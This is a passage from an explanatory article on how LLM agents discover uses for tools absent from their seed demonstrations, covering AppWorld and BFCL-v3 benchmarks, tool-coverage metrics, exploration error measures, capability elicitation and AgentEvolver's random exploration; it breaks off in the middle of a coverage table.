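# Experience-guided exploration: how LLM agents find uses for tools their demonstrations never showed

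## What do seed demonstrations leave out of an agent's tool use?

Experience-guided exploration helps an AI agent do more with the tools it already has. The agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, and its tools are functions it can call, for example to search a mailbox or send a payment. Developers usually introduce an agent to its tools through a small set of example tasks, called seed demonstrations, but some tools never appear in them. Experience-guided exploration uses the record of the agent's runs on those tasks to identify tools it neglected or kept failing with, then has the agent try them. In *SkillX*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the method to extend a store of written know-how for agents.

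### How an agent works with tools

The agent works in a loop. It reads the request, calls a tool, reads what comes back, and chooses the next call based on everything so far. One run of the agent on a task is called a rollout. Each rollout produces one trajectory, which is the full sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, where each a is an action and each o is an observation, such as a returned result or an error message. A language model's output is partly random, so four rollouts on the same task can produce four different trajectories.

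*JudgeMix* (Hsieh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prints a full trajectory for the request "Name the artist most recommended to me on Spotify", with the app's name masked. A fairly small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, handled most of the task, and a stronger one, GLM-5.1, took over where it went wrong. The agent listed the available apps, then the functions of the music app, then fetched the user's stored passwords. Its first attempt to log in failed because it passed an "email" to a function that accepts only a "username" and a "password". A guess at the function that shows the user's account failed in much the same way. GLM-5.1 supplied a working login. The smaller model then read the documentation for the recommendations function, called it, and got 20 songs. It found one more song on the second page and none after that, then counted the artists across all 21 and submitted the name that appeared three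 times.

A skill is a reusable written description of how to do something with one or more tools, which a model distils from trajectories like this one. For the same request, Wang and colleagues show a plan that starts with logging in and ends with returning the artist's name. They also show a separate entry on logging in to Spotify with stored credentials, which gives the parameters, the output and the pattern of calls. Written lessons like these can also include warnings. One in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) is to read every page of recommendations when the task is to find the most or least recommended item, which is how the 21st song was found.

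A skill library stores the agent's skills. For each new task, a retrieval program finds the skills whose text is closest in meaning to the task and adds them to the agent's prompt. If the library is built only from the seed runs, it can cover only the tool uses that appear in them.

### AppWorld, BFCL-v3 and τ²-Bench

The Spotify request comes from AppWorld, a simulated world of nine everyday apps. *ProST* (2025) lists them as Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Todoist, SimpleNote, Splitwise, Phone and FileSystem. Together they have 457 API endpoints and data for around 100 fictional users. Each endpoint is a tool, a function that the agent can call by writing short Python programs. Automatic tests then check the state of the apps, so any sequence of calls that produces the right end state passes.

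AppWorld's tasks come in scenarios of three. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) explains that the tasks in a scenario share similar instructions but have different users. The original AppWorld paper reports 105 training tasks, but *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) counts 90 in the public release, and Wang and colleagues also use 90, which makes 30 scenarios.

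The two test sets are Test-Normal, with 168 tasks, and Test-Challenge, with 417. Every Test-Challenge task needs at least one endpoint from Amazon or Gmail. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToolCompass* that no training task needs either app. Wang and colleagues test on Test-Normal, where the apps are familiar, but still report that its tasks use the endpoints in different patterns from the training tasks. Hsieh and colleagues describe the same test set as in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the training data. Both descriptions can be true, because a familiar app may have dozens of endpoints that no training task required.

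The drop from Test-Normal to Test-Challenge can't be attributed to missing demonstrations alone, because the challenge tasks are evidently harder in other ways too. Fang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026, no training on AppWorld's tasks, and its success rate still fell from 70.24% on Test-Normal to 63.07% on Test-Challenge.

BFCL-v3, the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model can produce correct function calls, including over several turns of conversation. In one task, the agent must lock a car's doors and press the brake pedal before it starts the engine. A task counts as solved only when the agent makes every required call and gets the right results. The benchmark has more than 1,800 test items. Wang and colleagues randomly split its basic multi-turn category into 50 training and 150 test tasks.

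τ²-Bench puts the agent in customer service for a shop, an airline or a telecoms company, where it talks to a simulated user and has to follow business rules. Its tools are few and simple, and its training tasks already show many of the patterns that the agent will need. For that reason Wang and colleagues left it out when they measured what exploration adds. It is a useful contrast with AppWorld: a small seed set is less of a handicap when there are few tools to learn.

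In the AppWorld and BFCL-v3 experiments, the agent attempted every test task four times. Avg@4 is the average success rate over the four runs, and Pass@4 is the share of tasks solved at least once. The two can differ widely. Without a skill library, Qwen3-32B had an Avg@4 of 27.68% on AppWorld's Test-Normal tasks (186 successes in 672 runs) and a Pass@4 of 47.62% (80 of 168 tasks). A high Pass@4 with a low Avg@4 suggests that the agent can solve many of the tasks but often fails to. If the agent never finds the tool that a task depends on, that task adds nothing to either figure.

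### Why a small seed set leaves gaps

*TabAgent* (2026) reports that the average Test-Challenge task in AppWorld uses 10.5 different endpoints. If each of the 30 training scenarios used that many, its three variants used the same ones, and no two scenarios shared any, the 90 training tasks would require roughly 315 of AppWorld's 457 endpoints. The true figure is almost certainly well below that, because so many tasks begin with the same few calls to fetch passwords and log in. The training tasks don't use Amazon or Gmail at all, and AppWorld's apps average about fifty endpoints each.

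The artist task shows how little of an app a single run covers. The agent successfully used only two of the music app's endpoints, the ones for login and recommendations. The list it had printed at the start also included an endpoint for downloading a subscription receipt, which it had no reason to use.

Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025), in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, studied whether an agent could learn functions purely from examples of their use, so every function in their test tasks had to appear in the training tasks. Splitting the tasks at random and discarding test tasks with unseen functions could have removed a large part of the test set, so they had to build the split one function at a time.

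Which tools the seed runs cover also depends on the model that performs them, because many training pipelines keep only successful trajectories. Across 720 runs on AppWorld's training tasks, Hsieh and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 succeeded 89.7% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 32.8% of the time, and the smaller Qwen3.5-2B never. A library built only from the smallest model's successes would be empty. With a middling model, the first tools to go missing are presumably those that only the hard tasks need.

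More runs do not necessarily help, because agents use a few tools for most of their calls. In the coding-agent records that *TraceLab* (2026) examines, the three most used tools accounted for over 80% of Claude's calls, out of 54 tools in the record, and 95% of Codex's, out of 31. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports that four tools made up 92% of the calls in the Claude Code runs it analyses. Uneven use isn't a fault in itself, since human programmers also spend much of the day opening and editing files. But it means that another hundred runs of the same sort will mostly document tools the agent already knows.

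Agents also repeat themselves in the order of their calls, which Jia and Li (2026), in *AutoTool*, call "tool usage inertia". They ran an agent in ScienceWorld, a text simulator of simple science experiments, collected 322 trajectories with 6,014 tool calls, and measured the uncertainty of the next call in bits of entropy. Given only how often the agent uses each tool, the uncertainty is 3.50 bits, roughly that of a choice among 11 equally likely tools. Knowing the previous call reduces it to 2.52 bits, or about six tools, and knowing the previous two reduces it to 1.93 bits, or about four. Both drops are statistically significant (p < .001). After the action "go to", the next call was "look around" 88.7% of the time.

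The preprint of the same work, *AutoTool* (2025), repeats the analysis on ToolBench, a large collection of real web APIs. Given the current tool, the uncertainty about the next one is 3.62 bits, which is 65.96% lower than if every tool were equally likely. This is weaker evidence of inertia, because the reduction combines the effect of some tools being more popular with the effect of the order of the calls.

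Some of this pattern comes from the logic of the task rather than neglect. An agent has little reason to enter a room without looking at it, and it has to log in before it can reach private data. The detailed figures also describe only one agent in one simulator, and entropy measures how ordered the calls are, not which useful tools went unused. Jia and Li designed their system to reduce calls to the language model. It predicts the next tool call from past sequences and skips the model when the prediction looks good enough, which cut model calls by 15 to 25%. This design can still perpetuate habits, because it picks candidates from tools that have followed the recent calls before and so can never propose a tool with no recorded call. Jia and Li capped these automatic calls at 30% of the total and did not allow two in a row.

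Fang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that sticking to known calls hurts performance. They compared two ways of training Qwen3.5-9B on AppWorld. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, rewards a run for its final outcome, while MatchTIR also rewards individual calls for matching a reference solution. MatchTIR scored higher on Test-Normal, 75.60% against 70.83%. On the tasks that need Amazon or Gmail, it scored lower, 58.27% against 61.15%, and tried far fewer calls. That gap is modest, but the smaller Qwen3.5-4B showed the same reversal. The extra difficulty of Test-Challenge cannot explain the reversal, since both methods were tested on the same tasks.

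### Under-used, failure-prone and never-invoked tools

An under-used tool is one that the agent rarely calls. The agent's record holds a working example or two, but these cover only a few conditions. For example, if an agent had called the recommendations function only for users with fewer than 20 recommended songs, its trajectories would not show that the results can run to a second page. Repeating the same call would not add the variety that the record lacks.

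A failure-prone tool, one whose calls often fail, may give an agent plenty of evidence that is hard to interpret. Sometimes the error message gives the answer, as with the login that required a username. Wrong parameters are a common cause. Patel and colleagues found that an agent's success rate fell by up to 39% when the description it worked from gave the wrong parameters for a function. At other times, the problem is an earlier step. In a second run that Hsieh and colleagues printed, a search of the user's contacts returned an authorisation error because the agent had not yet logged in to the phone app. An agent in Patel and colleagues' study tried to answer an email using an invented ID, and the function returned "Email not found". The same function worked once the agent had searched for the message. In cases like these, retrying the tool alone teaches the agent little, because it needs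 to learn what has to come first.

Counting error messages also misses some failures. As Patel and colleagues note, a mail function can report success when the agent has emailed the wrong person, so the tool would look reliable if judged by its error count.

A log of calls does not show which tools were never invoked, so someone has to compare it with the full list of tools. (The 54 and 31 tools in *TraceLab* are only those that appear in the record.) The log also doesn't show why a tool was never called. Perhaps no seed task needed it, or the agent overlooked it or used a familiar substitute. The agent has only the documentation to rely on, which Patel and colleagues describe as often missing, out of date or inconsistent. AppWorld's agents are better off because they can look up any endpoint before calling it, so they can in principle use a tool that was never invoked, but they have no experience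 of what it does when called.

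## Why does tool coverage matter for measuring what an agent can do?

An agent may be able to use a tool it has never called, but a test can't show whether it can unless one of the tasks needs that tool. Suppose an agent passes every task in a test, and none of the tasks involves scheduling an email. The agent could be perfect at scheduling emails or fail every time, and its test result would be the same.

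A test score is a lower bound on what an agent can do. Each task calls for certain tools, so a pass is evidence that the agent can use those tools in roughly the way the task required. It gives no direct evidence, good or bad, about any other tool. The more tools a test leaves out, the further the agent's actual ability may exceed what the test showed.

The agent's preparation limits the score in a similar way. If an agent fails because its skill library has no entry for the tool a task needs, the same model might pass after practicing with that tool. Wang and colleagues improved weaker models' results by around 10% by giving them prompts with skills that a stronger model had collected. The weaker models themselves did not change, so their earlier scores had understated what they could do with better preparation.

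### Two agents with the same score

Two agents can get the same test score even if one can reliably use far more tools than the other. For example, two agents might have the same 40 tools and take a test whose tasks need only ten of them. Both use eight of the ten reliably, so both score 80%. Of the 30 tools outside the test, agent A would use 27 reliably and agent B only three. Agent A can therefore reliably use 35 of the 40 tools (87.5%), and agent B 11 (27.5%).

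If an agent has N tools, the test covers E of them, and the agent is reliable on r of those, then the number of tools it can use reliably is between r and r + (N − E). For both agents here, this range is 8 to 38. Its width, N − E, shrinks as coverage grows, regardless of the results. Suppose the evaluator tests 20 more tools, and A is reliable on 18 of them and B on two. The range is now 26 to 36 for A and 10 to 20 for B, so the test shows that A can reliably use more tools than B.

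The lower bound on what agent B can do is eight tools out of 40, not 80%. Anyone who read 80% as an estimate for the whole toolset would overrate agent B by more than 50 percentage points. The count of eight can also be too high if some passes were lucky guesses or the model had memorised the answers.

An agent may not handle other tools as well as the ten in the test, because the tools in a test are rarely a random sample. They tend to be the common ones, and the tools left out may be harder or work differently. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tentatively suggests in a July review of capability metrics that an overall pass rate could be enough if tasks ranked in the same order of difficulty for every agent. Two agents with equal scores would then have much the same abilities, unlike A and B. Results in one domain may also not carry over to another.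 METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. In a January note on its limitations, METR (2026) reports that time horizons for maths were fairly similar to those for software and research tasks, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Four levels of coverage

Higher coverage narrows the range only if the calls were informative. A script that called each of AppWorld's 457 endpoints once, with no arguments, would reach 100% coverage by the loosest definition but produce mostly error messages. Stricter definitions need two counts for each tool t: nₜ, the number of calls to it, and sₜ, the number of those calls that had the intended effect. An evaluator has to check the effect separately because some failures produce no error message.

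The table applies four definitions to one imaginary set of runs by an agent with N = 40 tools.

| Level | Formula | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Called | tools with nₜ ≥ 1, divided by N | 24/40 = 60% |
| Called successfully | tools with sₜ ≥ 1, divided by N | 18/40 = 45% |
| Used reliably | tools with nₜ ≥ 5 and sₜ/nₜ ≥ 0.8, divided by N | 10/40 = 25% |
| Used in combination | pairs of tools that worked together in a successful run, divided by N(N − 1)/2 | 39/780 = 5% |

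Six of the 24 tools the agent called never worked. Another eight worked at least once but did not meet the reliability standard, five because the agent had called them fewer than five times and three because too many calls failed. A developer could accurately report either 60% or 5% coverage for these runs, depending on how they defined coverage.

Five calls with 80% success is a lenient standard for reliability. A tool that works only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of working five times in a row. To be 95% confident that a tool works at least 80% of the time, a tester needs 14 successes in a row from independent calls, so repeating one call with the same arguments isn't enough. Testing all of AppWorld's endpoints this way would take at least 6,398 calls.

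Coverage of combinations depends heavily on the denominator. AppWorld has 104,196 possible pairs of endpoints, most of which have no sensible use together. A better denominator would be the number of pairs in which one tool's result can be the input to the other. If the imaginary agent's tools formed 130 such pairs, and these included all 39 pairs it had used, coverage would be 30% instead of 5%.

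Combinations of tools need their own level of coverage because tools that work separately can still fail together. In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks mainly test whether an agent can solve a single task with a fixed set of tools, so they give little information about how well it builds larger procedures from those tools. Their 126 tasks repeat the same kinds of steps, and the agent can save a successful chain of tool calls as code and run it again. The share of saved chains that ran successfully correlated with task success (r = 0.65), though Chen and colleagues partly attribute this to coding ability. When agents built chains out of other chains, errors spread from one to the next, even though the individual chains usually ran successfully.

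### Exploration Checkpoint Coverage

Researchers have recently begun to measure exploration separately from success on tasks. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, introduced Exploration Checkpoint Coverage (ECC), which applies the idea of coverage to a whole environment. A program reads the simulator's internal state and lists checkpoints, the facts that a competent explorer should discover. They include places, objects and "affordances", which are things the agent can do with an object, such as opening a drawer. The program removes duplicates and irrelevant items, which leaves M checkpoints. Then

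ECC = (number of checkpoints the agent discovered) / M

ECC uses text matching to decide what the agent has discovered, so it does not depend on another model's judgement. A place counts once the agent receives its description, and an object counts once it appears after the agent has interacted with or examined something. An affordance counts only if the agent carries out the action successfully. ECC therefore combines rough equivalents of "called" and "called successfully". One success is enough for an affordance to count, so a high ECC does not imply reliable use.

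Ye and colleagues placed agents in three text simulators, ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld, and TextCraft (gathering materials and crafting items). The agents had no task, only an instruction to explore for up to 100 steps. A fixed agent, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks with an exploring agent's notes in its prompt. The table gives averages over the three simulators, and the last column compares Qwen3-4B's success rate with and without the notes.

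| Explorer | ECC | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on tasks raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 23.4% to 73.9% but reduced its tool coverage, measured by ECC, by about a third. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the drop in coverage.

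In one ALFWorld bedroom, a model trained only on tasks looked around once and declared itself done, with an ECC of zero. A model also rewarded for ECC spent 49 steps there and discovered 87% of the checkpoints. It learned, for example, that it could carry only one object at a time and had to open a drawer to see inside. The task-trained model may have scored low partly because it tends to stop when it has no goal, rather than because it can't explore.

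An agent can learn to explore broadly and still succeed at tasks. When Ye and colleagues mixed one exploration rollout into training for every five task rollouts, Qwen3-4B's average success rate reached 77.2%, compared with 73.9% from task training alone. When the model could explore before each task, the rate rose to 79.5%.

The fixed agent's results are harder to interpret. Notes from explorers with an ECC of about 30% or less made it slightly worse, while notes from GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had much higher ECC, helped it. But these two are also stronger models and probably wrote better notes, so the gain may not come from coverage alone. Claude's ECC of 89.5% also shows that not all models from 2025 explored as weakly as the small open ones.

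ECC requires a list of everything there is to discover, which a simulator can supply and most real environments can't. Tools are an easier case because the developer normally has the full list of them. But the developer doesn't have a list of the conditions under which each tool behaves differently.

### Exploration and exploitation errors

A broad search can still waste many steps. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) count them in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. They distinguish exploration (looking for new information) from exploitation (acting on what the agent already knows). Their agent moves one cell at a time around a grid map and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells contain subtasks, many of which the agent can complete only after finishing others. The agent succeeds when it completes a final goal. The subtasks have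 meaningless symbols for names, so the agent can't use general knowledge to guess what comes next.

At every step, a program works out which cells are worth heading for:

- If no known subtask is ready to complete, the targets are the unvisited cells next to visited ones, and the agent has to explore.
- If the final goal is ready, its cell is the only target, and the agent has to exploit what it knows.
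- If other known subtasks are ready, their cells are targets along with any unvisited cells. The agent may explore or exploit, unless no unvisited cells are left.

A move is an error if it neither enters a target cell nor brings the agent closer to one. That rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two targets, since each step brings it closer to one of them. The program therefore also keeps a "stale score" for the moves since the agent last made progress:

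S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of closed loops in the path, e counts trips between the same two neighbouring cells beyond the second, and n counts visits to the same cell beyond the second. When there are several targets, a move that raises S is an error too, unless it makes progress. The exploration error rate is the share of errors among the steps where exploring was a valid choice. The exploitation error rate is the same share among the steps where the agent could act on what it knew.

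Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained nearly all the variation in success (R² = 0.947), while the logarithm of the exploitation error rate explained almost none (R² = 0.006). Park and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is partly due to the task design, because an agent must find the subtasks that lead to the goal before it can reach it. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro explored differently even though both solved every map. In the second half of the runs, Gemini kept exploring new cells, while Claude tended to head straight for the goal.

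Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a structured summary of what it had learned about the map and the subtasks, instead of leaving it to work this out from its move history. Its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Experience-guided exploration relies on a similar record for tools, although the grid in this experiment, with symbols for subtasks, is far simpler than a set of real apps.

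A low exploration error rate does not imply high coverage, because an agent that happens to find the goal quickly may make no errors and still leave most of the map unseen. A high efficiency ratio, as defined in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), does not imply high coverage either. The ratio is the smallest number of exploration turns that could solve a problem divided by the number the model used, or zero if the model fails. A model that takes 40 turns where 10 would do gets 0.25. A model therefore scores highest if it stops exploring as soon as it can solve the problem, which is sensible for a single problem but not for learning a whole toolset.

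*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) also shows that agents with similar scores can differ in how well they explore. It separates the reward an agent loses by exploring too little from the reward it loses by making poor use of what it found. The returns of Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini did not differ significantly, but their losses from too little exploration did (p ≤ 0.01).

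### Capability elicitation

Evaluators face the lower-bound problem whenever they want to conclude that an advanced model can't do something dangerous. Capability elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance before judging it. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) aims for a score that reflects what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. Evaluators first fix the obvious problems, then sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could remove them.

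A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that works across almost all tasks, so the evaluator corrects it and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix and still counts against the agent if a good-faith effort on practice tasks does not remove it. A "tradeoff" has a fix that helps on some tasks but may do harm on others. METR lists using only a small subset of the available tools, even when they suit the task badly, as a spurious failure, such as when an agent navigates the web with command-line tools despite having a browsing tool. It classes relying too often on one tool over another as a tradeoff, presumably because bluntly telling the agent to use the neglected tool could lead the agent to overuse it.

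By this standard, a score that is low because the model neglected tools understates its ability, and the evaluator should correct the score. METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expects. The procedure also starts from failed tasks, so it can't detect neglect of a tool that none of the tasks needs.

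The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a checklist for the same work, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. AISI includes access to external tools among the techniques and asks researchers to make sure the model uses its tools appropriately. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Elsewhere, AISI warns that a pass rate alone does not show whether further engineering would let a model solve more tasks, and says it also increasingly analyses test transcripts. These transcripts show which tools an agent tried before it failed.

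Evaluators also get only a lower bound on what an agent can do if they stop a run too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its narrow cybersecurity test set were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) or more. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly two hours of human work to 14. If success is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. A larger budget gives an agent more chances to try unfamiliar tools on the tasks it has, but it doesn't show whether the agent can use tools that those tasks never call for.

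### Automated capability discovery

Having a model write new tests can reveal abilities that a fixed test misses. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) assigns one model the role of "scientist" and another, or a copy of the same one, the role of "subject". The scientist sees a random selection of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind of task, with code to score it. It discards proposals too similar to their nearest neighbours in the archive of earlier tasks. The subject attempts each remaining task several times, and the system records consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as failure modes.

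With GPT-4o (a 2024 model) in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple edits to a sentence in order. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and they largely agreed with the automatic scores (F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks. The automatic judge also passed slightly too many attempts, and a false pass raises the lower bound without justification.

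About 20% of new proposals still counted as novel at the end, compared with 27% over the whole run. Lu and colleagues conclude that they had not found all of GPT-4o's capabilities. They also can't calculate what share they had found, because nobody has a list of everything a model might do. Repeated runs gave similar collections of tasks, which could mean that the method is thorough or that the same scientist model misses the same tasks each time. For an agent with a fixed toolset, researchers can at least calculate what share of the tools they have covered, because they have the full list.

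### Weighting tools by use or by risk

High tool coverage may matter little if users never need most of the tools. Learning to download subscription receipts, for example, hardly makes an agent more useful to someone who only wants music recommendations. Experiments also give mixed evidence that more exploration brings better results. *EconEvals* (2025), which tests models on economic decisions such as procurement and scheduling, found a modest and statistically insignificant correlation between exploration rate and score in four out of six cases. In the interactive search problems of *Failing to Explore* (2026), however, simple explore-then-exploit programs beat the models on every task and at every budget. One model often settled near the first good solution it found and made most of its remaining attempts nearby. Exploration apparently helps much more when there is something better outside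 the familiar region.

The usual remedy for unequal importance is to give each tool a weight wₜ:

weighted coverage = Σ wₜxₜ / Σ wₜ

Here xₜ is 1 if tool t meets the chosen level of coverage and 0 if it doesn't. Plain coverage is the special case in which all the weights are equal. The earlier agent, which uses ten of its 40 tools reliably, has an unweighted coverage of 25%. If those ten tools account for 90% of the calls users need, its coverage weighted by use is 90%. Suppose that four of the other tools can send payments, delete files, change passwords or share private documents, and that the evaluator gives each of these four a risk weight of 16 and every other tool a weight of 1. The weights add up to 100, so the agent's coverage weighted by risk is 10%. Learning to use the payment tool reliably would raise coverage weighted by risk to 26%, but might barely change coverage weighted by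 use.

If tools are weighted by their use in the agent's own records, a tool that the agent never calls would get a weight of zero, and coverage would look complete despite the gap. The weights should instead come from what users ask for.

Even when a high share of calls is covered, many tasks may still need an uncovered tool. If each of the roughly ten endpoints in a typical Test-Challenge task had an independent 90% chance of being covered, only about 35% of such tasks could be done entirely with covered tools (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The real figure would be higher because many tasks share the same login steps, but it is better to count the tasks whose required tools are all covered.

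Measuring risk requires a different level of coverage as well as different weights. Someone who relies on an agent every day needs tools that work nearly every time, whereas a single successful call may be enough to do harm. An evaluator concerned with misuse should therefore count tools the agent has called successfully even once, and treat its ability to use a dangerous tool as unknown if no call has been recorded. The weights also depend on who might misuse the agent. AISI considers differences in attackers' technical skill, expertise and computing resources when it plans elicitation, and a tool that is harmless when most people use it may deserve a high weight for a capable attacker. Because the weights are matters of judgement, an evaluator should publish them with both the weighted and unweighted figures, and state the level of coverage used. Even a well-weighted figure can miss gaps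 within a tool, such as an option that no run has tried.

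## How does random exploration work, and where does it stall?

The most direct way to raise an agent's tool coverage is to let it try things in its environment without a task. Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025) built *AgentEvolver*, a training system that starts this way. They wanted practice tasks for reinforcement learning in environments that had none, so they had a model explore first and wrote the tasks afterwards. Wang and colleagues use this exploration method as the random-exploration baseline for their own method.

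### AgentEvolver's exploration, step by step

Exploration starts from an environment profile, a short description that a developer writes, often with a language model's help. It lists the entities in the environment, their attributes, and the operations an agent can perform on them. ModelScope's *Task Manager* documentation includes a sample profile in which Spotify is an entity with three attributes (saved songs, saved albums and playlists) and seven operations, such as following an artist or exporting the library. The profile goes into the explorer's prompt, so the explorer starts with a rough outline of the environment.

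Zhai and colleagues explore with Qwen-Plus, an Alibaba model larger than the one they later train. At each step, it reads the latest observation, reasons about what to try, and acts. It spends the first three steps looking at different parts of the environment. It then follows up whatever looked promising for another 17 steps in AppWorld or 27 in BFCL-v3.

In this deeper phase, the explorer sees only its most recent observations, which should keep it from settling into one pattern of behaviour. It is unclear how many it sees, because Zhai and colleagues define N_d as the number of visible observations, but in their experimental settings they give 17 and 27 as values of N_d and call them exploration steps. If 17 is both the number of steps and the number of visible observations, the restriction hardly matters in AppWorld, because the explorer would lose sight of only the first few observations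 in a 20-step run.

Next, a model turns each trajectory into tasks. It condenses the trajectory to actions and results, then writes a request that those actions would have fulfilled. The request is shaped by the developer's preferences, which in these experiments were for hard tasks with two entities, three attributes and three operations. The model also extracts a reference solution from the same trajectory. For example, if the explorer happened to list a user's playlists and remove a song from one of them, the task could be to remove that song, and the solution would be the calls that did it. Because the solution comes from what the explorer stumbled on, a task can be harder than anything the agent could yet solve unaided.

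The system discards a new task if its wording overlaps too much with an existing one, and it steers task writing away from similar meanings. Finally, an agent runs each reference solution in the environment. The system drops the task if the solution fails, because the model probably made part of it up. A tool that the explorer never reached is unlikely to appear in the remaining tasks.

### What "random" means

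Zhai and colleagues' method goes by three names, each partly accurate. They call it "curiosity-guided", Wang and colleagues call it random exploration, and ModelScope calls it the "RandomWalk Strategy", which it describes as sampling entities and operations at random.

The "curiosity" comes from the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. A language model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ and picks it with probability

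pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. A low T makes the model pick its favourite almost every time, and a high T flattens the odds. Zhai and colleagues describe their explorer as a high-temperature model, but they set T to 1, which uses the model's own probabilities without flattening them at all. If the model considers a login call 90 times as likely as a call to download a receipt, then at T = 1 it will log in 90 times as often. At T = 2 the ratio would fall to about nine. (This treats the choice of a tool as a single pick, whereas a model writes a call token by token.) So there is chance in every action, but the odds still follow the model's habits.

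The method is random in that, unlike experience-guided exploration, it doesn't use a record of past tool use to choose its target. A new rollout has no information about which tools earlier rollouts called, failed with or ignored, so ten rollouts can all end up exploring the same playlists. The check for duplicate tasks does keep a record, but it runs after exploration, when the rollout has already used its steps.

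In other respects the method is guided. The profile points the explorer towards certain operations, the model has general knowledge of how apps work, and the switch from breadth to depth is a rough plan. A caller that picked functions and arguments at random would get little except error messages.

The terms are also confusing because AgentEvolver has a second component, "self-navigating", whose stated purpose is "experience-guided exploration". It retrieves written lessons from earlier runs to help the agent with a task it has already received. Unlike the record in Wang and colleagues' method, it does not determine which tools to try.

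### What unguided exploration achieves

Zhai and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on the resulting tasks. The table gives avg@8, the average success rate over eight runs per task, as a percentage.

| Training tasks | AppWorld, 14B model | BFCL-v3, 14B model | AppWorld, 7B model | BFCL-v3, 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.0 | 41.6 | 1.8 | 29.8 |
| Synthesised after exploration | 44.3 | 60.3 | 23.2 | 49.0 |
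| The benchmark's own | 46.1 | 68.6 | 16.1 | 58.8 |
| Both | 48.4 | 73.0 | 21.8 | 65.3 |

On AppWorld, the synthesised tasks brought the larger model within two points of its score with the benchmark's own training tasks, and they helped the smaller model more than the benchmark's tasks did. On BFCL-v3, they fell eight to ten points short of the benchmark's tasks. Unguided exploration is therefore a strong baseline. A guided method has to beat an agent that has already improved through unguided exploration, because a comparison with an unprepared agent would overstate the method's benefit.

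The gain comes only partly from learning particular tools. When Zhai and colleagues trained the 14B model only on AppWorld tasks, it scored 56.0% on BFCL-v3. That was a gain of 14.4 points, compared with 18.7 points from training on tasks synthesised for BFCL-v3 itself. The model had not practised on any BFCL-v3 tools, so most of that improvement must be general skill at calling functions over several turns. Training on BFCL-v3 tasks raised the AppWorld score only from 18.0% to 22.9%, compared with 44.3% from training on AppWorld's own tasks. Experience with the benchmark's own tools seems to matter much more on AppWorld, so AppWorld is the better place to look for an effect of tool coverage.

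The results also depend on how the system grades the agent's attempts. The synthesised tasks have no automatic tests, so another model judges each attempt. The tasks barely improved the agent when the judge had no detailed scoring rules. Adding the rules helped, and adding the reference solutions, which also come from the exploration, helped much more.

A hundred synthesised tasks gave most of the benefit, and increasing the number to 200 and then 500 added progressively less. Zhai and colleagues take the strong early result as evidence that the tasks are diverse. The shrinking gains could also mean that the explorer keeps returning to the same places, and success rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

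### The arithmetic of stalling

A simple calculation illustrates how much of a toolset an explorer could reach if each step were one call. In AppWorld, a step is a short program that may call several endpoints or none.

Wang and colleagues allow one exploration rollout per training task, which makes 90 rollouts in AppWorld. At Zhai and colleagues' 20 steps per rollout, the explorer has n = 1,800 calls to spread over N = 457 tools. If each call goes to tool t with probability pₜ, independently of the other calls, the expected share of tools called at least once is

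coverage = (1/N) Σₜ [1 − (1 − pₜ)ⁿ]

The term (1 − pₜ)ⁿ is the chance that all n calls miss tool t. The result depends almost entirely on how evenly the calls are spread across tools. The table compares a uniform choice with two skewed ones. In the first skewed case, use falls off as 1/rank, so the second and third most popular tools get one half and one third as many calls as the most popular. In the second, use falls off as 1/rank², so those tools get one quarter and one ninth as many.

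| How calls are spread | Share of calls to the top three tools | Coverage after 1,800 calls | Coverage after 18,000 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.7% | 98% (448 tools) | nearly 100% |
| 1/rank | 27% | 72% (328 tools) | nearly 100% |
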